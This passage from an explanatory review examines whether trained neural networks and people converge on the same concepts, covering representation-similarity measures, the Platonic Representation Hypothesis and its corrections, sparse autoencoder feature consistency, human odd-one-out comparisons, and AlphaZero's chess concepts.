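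Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might have the same concepts spread across many units rather than assigned to individual ones. They analysed combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder network still produced recognisable variations. The result also held for networks made only of ReLUs.

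Like the two hypothetical gear networks, the skull networks behave identically but differ inside. The experiment also counts against the idea that networks reliably pick out information that is present in several places. Each half of the skull nearly determines the other, but the trained network did not use this redundancy. Training did not require it to, because the training data included every pixel and the network had enough capacity to compute each half separately.

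The experiment does not bear directly on generalisation, because there were no new inputs to test the networks on. It also uses an unusual network for comparison. People had chosen that network's ancestors, so its orderly structure may partly reflect their taste and the gradual way it grew. Kumar and colleagues present the work as a position paper, and most of their evidence comes from a few small image networks.

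Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. Their first example is GPT-3, a model from 2020. It correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but counted ten animals when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This is slight evidence about one old model. They acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the underlying fractures might remain, as they do in the network that draws a perfect skull.

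### How concept directions form during training

The experiments so far mostly test which concepts a network has after training. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how consistently a network encodes a concept and how that consistency changes during training. Suppose a network sees squares and circles that are either red or blue. Subtracting its average activity for red circles from its average activity for red squares gives a direction for shape. The same subtraction for blue shapes gives a second direction. If the two directions are parallel, the network encodes shape the same way for both colours.

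Yang and colleagues measure this with the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. They call the measure "abstraction", but "alignment" avoids confusion with abstraction in the sense of a summary. Each direction has a part that is the same for both colours and a part that reverses between them. If the squared lengths of these parts are *s* and *r*, and the parts are at right angles to each other, the alignment is

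(*s* − *r*) / (*s* + *r*).

For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derive an exact formula for how this number changes during training. At first, each part grows in proportion to its current size, so the part the data favour becomes larger. Once both parts are large, their growth slows and the other partly catches up. If the data favour the shared part, alignment can therefore rise to a peak and then fall. With very small starting weights, the peak comes close to 1 and lasts long enough that it might look permanent.

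The final ratio of *r* to *s* is the square root of the product of the corresponding ratios in the inputs and the targets (the outputs the network is trained to produce). If those ratios are 1/4 and 1/25, the final ratio is 1/10 and the alignment is about 0.82. Alignment ends at 1 only if the reversing part is absent from the inputs or the targets. In this example, a linear network with five hidden layers would reach about 0.90, because extra layers give more influence to the targets, which are more consistent than the inputs.

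The linear model gives some support for convergence, since its final alignment depends on the data and the number of layers but not on the starting weights. But networks that start with different weights can have quite different alignments before training has fully settled. A concept can also be partly consistent, so asking only whether a network has it is too simple.

The exact results assume two yes-or-no concepts, a particular symmetry in the data, and a final layer that is always optimal for the current features. In networks with ReLUs, the final alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Yang and colleagues tested the theory on convolutional networks that classified pictures of coloured shapes, using 20 random seeds. In one network, alignment rose, fell and levelled off well below 1. As predicted, larger starting weights lowered the peak, and deeper networks ended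 with higher alignment.

They also prove that, in very wide networks, ReLUs and some similar functions can only weaken a positive alignment or leave it unchanged. To see whether this applied to a much larger model, they measured how consistently Gemma 4, a language model from Google, encoded 18 relations between languages, such as that between an English word and its Spanish translation. When they removed the non-linear function from the block just before the measured layer, alignment rose for all 18 relations. Linear probes trained on some word pairs and tested on others became about one percentage point more accurate on average.

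## How similar the insides of large trained networks are

Unlike the small tasks, photographs and ordinary text come with no list of known concepts. Researchers therefore mostly compare large networks with one another, and most of their measures do not identify any particular concept.

### Three ways to compare two networks

Each layer of a network encodes an input as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. We can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the layers may differ in size and the tenth unit in one needn't correspond to the tenth unit in the other. Most measures instead compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

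For example, suppose two networks each encode a dog, a wolf, a cat and a lion, using two numbers for each animal, and the four animals lie at the corners of a rectangle. One side of the rectangle separates the dog family from the cat family, and the other separates tame animals from wild ones. In network A, the family side has length 3 and the tameness side has length 2. In network B, the lengths are swapped.

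Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. With *k* = 1, the dog's neighbour is the wolf in A and the cat in B. The other three animals also have different neighbours in the two networks, so the score is 0. With *k* = 2, the dog's neighbours are the wolf and the cat in both networks, and the score is 1. Neighbours picked at random would score 1/3 on average with *k* = 1 and 2/3 with *k* = 2.

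Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. It places the origin at the centre of the points, then calculates the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results. These are the similarities to the dog:

| Network | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −3.25 |
| B | 3.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | −3.25 |

If *K* and *L* are the full tables of similarities for the two networks, then

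CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²).

Here CKA is 72/97, or about 0.74. It would be 1 if the tables were identical or differed only in scale.

The third method is to learn a map that translates one network's encodings into the other's. In this example, a linear map that shrinks one side of the rectangle and stretches the other does this perfectly. A related method, model stitching, uses a learned map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then tests whether the combined network still works.

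The same two networks therefore score 0, 0.74 or 1, depending on the measure. Neighbour overlap does not depend on exact distances or on anything beyond the *k*th neighbour. CKA does not change when a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Translation is unaffected by any distortion that the map can undo, so with a flexible enough map, any two representations that contain the same information can score as similar.

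### From matching units to a shared model of reality

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several networks and tried to match their units one to one, one to many, and in groups. According to the summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), image networks reliably learned edge detectors in their early layers, but more abstract features sometimes differed between networks. This only modestly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since an edge is much closer to the pixels than a concept such as "dog".

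Also in 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that image networks' early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites this work and proposes something much broader, that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

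They first compared 78 image networks, using the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs. They also tested the networks on 19 other tasks, counting a task as solved if a network reached at least 80 per cent of the best network's performance. Networks that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. However, 56 of the 78 had learned from special-purpose image collections, many of them synthetic, so some of the weaker networks may have disagreed because they had seen unusual images.

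Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models by giving the image networks 1,024 Wikipedia images and the language models their captions. For every pair of layers, they calculated how much the ten nearest neighbours of each image overlapped with those of its caption, then kept the score of the pair with the most overlap. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with the image networks.

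The highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that on average 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain. Some of the highest scores came from CLIP, a family of image networks trained on captioned pictures, and its scores fell after further training on image classification.

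The trend also depended on the measure. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend in their early attempts with CKA. They preferred neighbour overlap because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but using neighbour overlap makes the evidence narrower than the hypothesis.

They also prove a convergence result for an idealised world. A contrastive learner trains to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best possible learner gives two observations *a* and *b* a similarity of

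log( P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ) + constant.

The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 1.4. If pictures and sentences were both one-to-one encodings of the same events, the probabilities would be the same for both, so an image learner and a text learner would arrive at the same similarities. Real captions aren't one-to-one encodings, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Some sentences are also hard to convey in a picture, such as Huh and colleagues' example, "I believe in the freedom of speech".

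### Do more tasks leave fewer solutions?

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, whereas small ones may learn different approximations to it. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Finally, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possibilities.

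The argument about tasks is close to the claim that networks select from a small class of functions. Part of it is certainly true, because any representation that works for a hundred tasks also works for the first ten, so adding tasks can't enlarge the set of representations that work. But that set can shrink and still be enormous. In the earlier example of a network with 10 million 32-bit parameters, if each new task ruled out 99.9 per cent of the remaining settings, it would take about 32 million tasks to reduce the number of settings to the number of functions in the illustrative class of ten-concept rules. Many settings compute the same function, so the true number of tasks could be far smaller, but the argument provides no way to estimate it.

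The argument also depends on when the tasks rule out the alternatives. If the "tasks" are the training examples, the set of remaining options depends on the sample, so the bound for finite classes does not apply. The argument works better when earlier tasks have narrowed the options before the sample for a new task is drawn.

Even a huge number of tasks may not determine which concepts a network learns, as with the two gear networks that gave the same answers using different features. If a network answers every task with a weighted sum of its features, any reversible linear mixing of those features would work equally well. Huh and colleagues rely on simplicity bias to rule out the more complicated representations, but the simplest feature that fits the data may not be a useful concept.

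The argument about network size assumes that there is a single best representation. Larger networks can also represent more functions, which by itself weakens the standard guarantees of generalisation. Their effective hypothesis class would be smaller only if their bias towards simplicity more than outweighed the increase in available functions.

### Correcting the scores for size and chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures give large networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. If a layer has many more units than there are inputs, random encodings of those inputs are all about equally dissimilar, so the table of similarities between them has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Two unrelated wide layers therefore produce similar tables and get a high CKA score.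 The comparisons between images and text used layers with up to eight times as many units as inputs. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to search, which raises the highest score expected by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* then becomes

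(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, for example, becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

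A correlation of 0.45 does not rule out wider convergence, and the correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the threshold for a maximum over layers rises with the number of dimensions a network effectively uses, which can hide a real trend. For the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from the features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

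### Agreement at larger scale

The number of images also affects the result. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original images as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With DINOv2, an image network, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, they obtained these scores:

| Images to search | Overlap of ten neighbours | Overlap of nearest neighbour |
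|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small collection, two networks may give an item the same nearest neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger one, the image network's nearest neighbour for a photo of a car might be a different car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of it, or 150,000 out of 15 million. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the trend in agreement with language ability levels off for recent models.

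Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the query, so smaller differences in distance are enough to make the two networks choose different ones. The rectangle of animals shows the same effect on a small scale, since its score changes from 0 to 1 when we count two neighbours instead of one.

But the change of scale alone does not explain the fall, because Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of networks trained on the same modality kept their agreement as the collection grew. Image networks can therefore represent fine details in similar ways even where language models represent them differently. Chance matches do not explain the fall either, since they account for only about 0.01 of the original score.

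Shi and colleagues also re-examined another 2026 finding, of wider agreement in minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. About 88 per cent of the links that image and language models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the finding mostly repeated the evidence from neighbour overlap.

The natural abstraction hypothesis allows one learner to keep information that another ignores, so broad agreement fits it better than it fits the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis. But agreement between networks about broad categories is a weak test, because their concepts within each category can still be very different. Captions also leave out much of what a photograph shows, such as the camera angle. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions improved agreement, but Koepke and colleagues report that richer captions did not produce agreement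 on fine details.

### Translating without a dictionary

The evidence for a shared geometry is stronger among text models. An embedding is a list of numbers that encodes a whole passage, usually so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated one model's embeddings into another's without using any examples of the same passage embedded by both models.

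The method depends on the overall shape of each collection of embeddings. If both collections have the same distinctive shape, it may be possible to fit one onto the other without knowing which points correspond. The translator is trained to produce embeddings that are hard to distinguish from real ones, to preserve the similarities between passages, and to return an embedding to where it started when it is translated there and back.

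For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues trained a translator on two separate sets of a million passages from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. The table gives the percentage of translated embeddings that were closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other 8,191 candidates.

| Translation | Without translating | After translating | Medical records, after translating |
|---|---|---|---|
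| Granite to GTR | 0 | 99 | 60 |
| GTR to GTE | 0 | 93 | 12 |
| E5 to GTR | 0 | 82 | 1 |
| GTE to Stella | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GTE and Stella are both built on BERT, an earlier language model, and their embeddings already matched. The other three pairs are built on different models, so their results are much more informative. The method cannot have memorised pairs of corresponding embeddings, because it never received any.

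However, for several pairs the correspondence mostly failed on medical records, which differ from the training passages. Translations to and from CLIP matched correctly between 0 and 72 per cent of the time. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. When they translated GTE into GTR, 1 per cent of the matches were correct using 10,000 GTE embeddings, compared with 81 per cent using 50,000. Their conjecture covers only networks with the same objective and modality, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis covers a much wider range of learners.

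Successful translation shows that the models' embeddings contain much of the same information in a similar arrangement. The models could still have different concepts, because the same arrangement is compatible with many different sets of features.

### Shared directions in the weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025), Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues looked for similarities in the networks' parameters. They collected networks with the same architecture, subtracted the average weights, and searched for a few directions that accounted for most of the remaining differences. If such directions exist, the average and a short list of coefficients, one per direction, are enough to approximate each network's weights.

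Researchers extracted a shared 16-dimensional subspace for the layers of about 500 image transformers, excluding the first and last layers. When they replaced the weights of five other networks with their closest approximations in this subspace, average accuracy fell only from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent.

In another experiment, Kaushik and colleagues fixed the shared directions and trained only about 10,000 coefficients on a new task, instead of 86 million parameters. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, was 90.1 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent for full training. On photographs of flowers, accuracy fell further, from 98.8 to 90.1 per cent. This experiment is closer to a direct test of a small hypothesis class than the similarity scores are. The directions came from networks that had not seen the new data, so the restricted class did not depend on the new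 sample.

With 50,000 examples and 32 bits for each number, the bound for finite classes falls from about 138 to about 1.5, but a bound above 1 is still useless. If four bits per coefficient were enough, the bound would be about 0.53. The experiment shows only that a good network exists in the restricted class, not that ordinary training would choose one.

Much of the similarity may come from a shared starting point. Kaushik and colleagues' 500 language adapters all modify the same Mistral model, and the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned, meaning that developers trained an existing network further. There is less evidence from networks trained from scratch. Using the shared subspace for nine such image networks gave an average accuracy of 77.9 per cent on new tasks, compared with 81.0 per cent for the original networks. Kaushik and colleagues compared networks only within each architecture, and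 they suggest that architecture may shape the weights more than other factors do. The shared weight directions could therefore reflect the network's design rather than the structure of the world.

### Do individual features recur?

To get closer to individual concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break another network's activity into features. Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder converts the activity **a** into a much longer list of numbers *z*ᵢ, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs it as

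**a** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … .

Each **d**ᵢ is a direction in the original network's activity, which researchers treat as a candidate feature. One feature might be active for percentage signs and another for adverbs of frequency. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but permits only a few features to be active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this method can't reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. If every hot gear in the data were also noisy, the autoencoder would have no basis for separating heat from noise.

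Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between the matched directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

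Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given autoencoder appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise. The share of features in common was smaller for autoencoders with more features and grew with longer training. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent, and earlier work with it had found that autoencoders trained on GPT-2 shared over 90 per cent of their features.

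These results show that the method of finding features is unreliable for listing or counting them. They do not show that different networks use different concepts, because the network was the same each time. If two autoencoders share only 30 per cent of their features on one network, a similar figure for two different networks would be weak evidence that the networks differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a universal list of what the network uses. This is a problem for anyone who uses such features as evidence that natural abstractions are discrete.

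*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids part of the problem by training one autoencoder for several language models. Learned adapters first convert each model's activity into a common space. For each model, the autoencoder activates 32 of its 32,768 features on a given input. Any two models share about 24 of these 32 features on the same input, when by chance they would share almost none. The overlap was similar for OLMo, a model left out of the autoencoder's training.

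This shows that one set of features can describe several models. But the adapters were meant to make the models comparable, so the overlap is not an independent measure of how similar the models were beforehand. Another autoencoder, trained from different starting weights, might also describe all the models equally well with a different set of features.

### Shared data and shared architecture

Large trained networks might be similar inside because the world has a structure that most learners discover, or because their developers trained them on the same web pages and used similar designs. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on the first explanation. Researchers have to vary the data, the task and the architecture to tell the two explanations apart.

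Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much networks' training data and tasks overlapped. Networks with more overlap in either had more similar representations, and the effect was strongest when both overlapped. Shared training data therefore probably explains some of the similarity between large models, although these experiments do not show how much would remain without it.

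The subject of the training data also matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares small image networks with the same training objective, type of architecture and size. Similarities between networks trained on photographs of places were more consistent across test sets than those between networks trained on the more varied ImageNet collection. The paper suggests that narrow training data may lead networks to the same specialised solution. The networks would then converge without a general model of reality.

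Architecture can make networks similar without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made these models less similar by this measure. The effect of wide layers on CKA may account for part of the random models' high score. Another possible reason is that passages with many words in common start out similar in any network, and random layers may preserve some of that similarity.

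Other measures give a different result. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the displacements between points in different networks and finds almost no similarity between untrained ones, so architecture alone can't explain the similarity it finds after training. But the paper acknowledges that models of this size cannot have completely independent training data, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of the shared structure of the world is an open problem.

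Comparing image networks with language models is one of the better available tests because one learns from pixels and the other from words, which reduces the overlap in their data. These comparisons also show the weakest agreement on fine details. The data are still not fully independent, since people chose what to photograph and what to write about. Huh and colleagues add that AI developers often aim for human-like performance and favour designs that suit existing computer chips, so the networks we have may be a narrow sample of possible learners.

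A better experiment would be to train networks with different architectures on separate data from the same environment, and then train other networks on data in the same format from an environment with a different structure. If the networks' concepts depended on the environment and not on the data format or architecture, that would be much stronger evidence for natural abstractions.

### A shared geometry is not a short list of concepts

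Two networks can get a perfect score on every measure of similarity and still have a large hypothesis class. For example, two networks that pass on the million pixel values of a photograph unchanged have the same neighbours, a CKA of 1 and a perfect translation between them, but they don't summarise anything. A linear classifier on their output has the same very high VC dimension as one applied directly to the pixels.

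Even perfect scores would not show that the concepts are discrete. If one network has separate units for a gear's speed and temperature, we can rotate these two axes by any angle to get units that each respond to a blend of the two. The rotation preserves all distances, so neighbour overlap and CKA do not change, and a linear map can undo it. These measures therefore cannot distinguish a network with two separate concepts from one that uses any of a continuous range of blends.

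*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a wolf at dusk. The pattern might represent "dog", with the wolf as a mistake, or "dog or wolf at dusk". Finding the same pattern in a second network does not settle which concept the two share. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may require examining how networks use their representations in tasks.

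Similarity scores are also averages over a chosen set of inputs, so they can miss differences on rare inputs, which mattered for both Nagarajan and Kolter's classifiers and Cifuentes's transducers. To show that networks select from a small class, researchers would need to put an upper bound on the number of functions that the networks compute from their shared representation. No similarity score, however high, provides that bound.

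## Whether networks and people use the same concepts

Trained networks often share data and design, so agreement between them may be weak evidence about other kinds of learner. Comparing networks with people is a harder test, because evolution shaped the human brain before any learning began, and children learn by moving about, handling things and talking. If people and networks still form the same concepts, the structure of the world becomes a better explanation than similarities between the learners. The test is imperfect because people took the photographs and wrote the text from which most networks learn. A network might pick up human concepts from this data that it would never have formed otherwise.

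### Picking the odd one out

Researchers can study how people group objects by showing them three, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, and asking which is least like the other two. People often disagree, which limits how well any model can predict individual answers. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people and put this limit at about 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

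In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the same task to two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The objects came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. These can form 1.06 billion triplets, so the researchers sampled about 4.7 million for each model and compared the models' answers with 4.7 million human answers.

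They then looked for a short list of dimensions that would explain each set of answers. A dimension gives every object a number, zero or higher, for how strongly the object has some property, such as being related to food. Two objects count as similar if they have high numbers on the same dimensions. The table shows, in percentages, how well 66 dimensions worked.

| Source of the answers | New answers predicted | Highest possible | Objects placed in the right category |
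|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 65.1 | 83.4 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| People | 64.1 | 67.2 | 87.1 |

The first column measures how well dimensions fitted to one source's answers predict more answers from that same source, not how well the source agrees with people. The last column, where chance is about 10 per cent, uses 18 broad categories such as animals and vehicles. Together they show that a short list of dimensions can describe how each source compares objects. Adding dimensions stopped helping at about 60 for both models and for people. Each source has the same total of 66 because Du and colleagues chose that number to match earlier work on people.

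All three lists also include dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only the human list has dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, and only the models' lists have dimensions for livestock, headwear and frozen treats. People understand "livestock", so the lists differ in which concepts matter most for judging similarity, not in which concepts a learner has.

A model that answers as people do may not organise concepts internally as they do. Du and colleagues tested this on 48 objects, using two models whose internal activity they could read. For Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text, similarities based on its answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but those based on its internal activity correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Human writing contains a great deal about how people compare things, so a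 model can learn to give human-like answers without organising its internal activity the same way.

Comparisons with brain recordings do not rely on people's answers, though they may still rely on the models' answers. Du and colleagues found that the models' dimensions corresponded strongly with activity in brain regions selective for bodies, places and faces. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concept representations from models trained only to predict text also predict human judgements and align with brain activity. Earlier studies cited in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that a language model's encoding of a caption is related to the brain's response to the matching photograph. Like the comparisons between networks, these results show how items are arranged,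 but not which concepts produce the arrangement.

### What vision networks have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing individual concepts in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They tested 162 vision networks on 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects, 12 for each object. For each network, they calculated how similarly it encoded every pair of photographs, then broke the resulting table down into 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100 dimensions across all the networks.

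To find out which dimensions recur, they paired the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means every network has an identical dimension, and 0 means the matches are no better than chance.

The highest score was 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single network typically agreed only to about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions scored roughly two thirds of the maximum the method could detect. Untrained networks scored close to zero, which suggests that architecture alone does not produce the agreement.

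For each of 1,059 representative dimensions, Mahner and colleagues then showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest and asked what the photographs had in common. People found no recognisable theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs by the kind of object or by a mixture of kind and appearance. The concepts that networks share are therefore mostly ones that people can recognise, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

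Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting human odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects (0.74). Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half matched 42 per cent of human choices, and the less universal half matched 37 per cent. Chance is 33 per cent and the human limit is near 67, so even the more universal half covers only about a quarter of the distance between them.

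Removing a less universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. So a large part of what these networks encode is specific to one or a few of them, and people can't make sense of much of it.

The cause of the agreement is less clear. Universality didn't depend significantly on architecture and had almost no correlation with a network's size or ImageNet accuracy, unlike the trend Huh and colleagues reported for neighbour overlap. But 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task, all belonged to groups with average scores between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks. Of these 25, the networks trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained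 on varied objects scored about 0.10. A network's training images and task therefore make some difference. Mahner and colleagues also point out that the networks they studied were built for tasks people find useful, and that their photographs show everyday objects.

Mahner and colleagues studied a small number of networks in an earlier paper, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), and found that the networks' dimensions were mostly visual and harder to interpret than human ones. Vision networks thus seem to give more weight to appearance than people do, while Du's models lacked several of the human dimensions for colour and shape. Both differences make sense if learners emphasise whatever their data and tasks make useful.

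Further training can bring networks closer to people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a vision model trained on human odd-one-out choices. It matched 61.7 per cent of the choices held back for testing, against a human limit of 66.7 per cent. Other networks trained to imitate the model's similarity scores then scored 21 to 74 per cent higher than before. Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks that had received this kind of training and found that eight had become more universal. Vision networks can evidently represent much of the way people organise concepts, but their usual training leaves them well short of it.

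### Features that people do not use

Some features that predict object categories well are invisible to people. An adversarial example is a photograph altered so slightly that it looks unchanged, but a network misclassifies it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made many such photographs and gave each one the network's wrong label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

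The network could not have learned this from the visible content of the training pictures, which would have taught it to call dogs cats. The faint alterations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Networks with different architectures could learn from the same altered pictures, so the patterns were not specific to one design.

These features are a serious problem for the claim that networks and people share concepts, because they are predictive and common to several architectures but no person uses them. They also count against Wentworth's suggestion that robustness to small changes in the data helps to explain why training favours natural abstractions, because a tiny alteration can reverse them and ordinary training still selects them. A defender can reply that a learner facing more varied conditions would have to abandon them. Ilyas and colleagues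 were less hopeful, concluding that making networks robust and interpretable would require building human assumptions into their training.

The result and Mahner's finding that shared dimensions are mostly recognisable could both be true, because the two methods measure different things. Mahner and colleagues work with distances between whole photographs, and a feature that varies only slightly from one photograph to another contributes little to those distances. Many networks could therefore share faint patterns that do not appear among the 50 dimensions.

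Vision networks also tend to rely more on texture, and less on shape, than people do. Yet *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* finds basic shape properties among the networks' dimensions, though their classifications may not reveal them. The difference may again lie in which concepts a learner uses for a task, rather than in which concepts it has.

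Language models' concepts differ from people's where text is a poor substitute for experience. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words, covering emotion, salience, mental imagery, the senses and bodily movement. In the 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closely matched people outside the sensory and motor domains but did worse within them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, an advantage associated with its additional training on images. The benefit seemed to extend to touch, perhaps because how a thing looks gives some indication of how it feels.

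Human concepts may also be more stable across tasks than those of networks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how people organise 30 items, both by having them list each item's features and by having them judge which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Three dimensions predicted 75 per cent of new human judgements, matching the average agreement between participants. The paper argues that the language models of the time had no such coherent structure. Those models are now old, so the difference may not hold for newer ones.

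### Chess without human games

Researchers can use chess to avoid the problem of training data made by people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, with no access to human games. Any human chess concept inside it must therefore come from the game itself, or from a bias that its learning method shares with human learning.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity. After training, the probes could accurately predict many of these concepts, although AlphaZero was never rewarded for playing or representing the game as people do. Many of the concepts became predictable during the same period of training, around when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. This timing suggests that training made the concepts easier to read from the network,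 and that the probes weren't simply computing them from the position of the pieces.

Probes find only the concepts that researchers look for, but the paper also breaks the network's activity into factors without specifying any concepts beforehand. Several of these factors were interpretable.

AlphaZero also has concepts that human players lacked. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues then searched AlphaZero's internal activity for new concepts and collected chess positions that illustrated each one. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions, and the paper concludes that people can understand and apply such concepts.

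These results fit the version of the hypothesis in which each learner uses some of a common stock of concepts and general-purpose learners can acquire the rest. Grandmasters and AlphaZero had overlapping sets of concepts, and the grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's. But centuries of competitive chess had not produced these concepts, and the grandmasters had to be taught them. This counts against the stronger idea that all good players automatically arrive at the same set.

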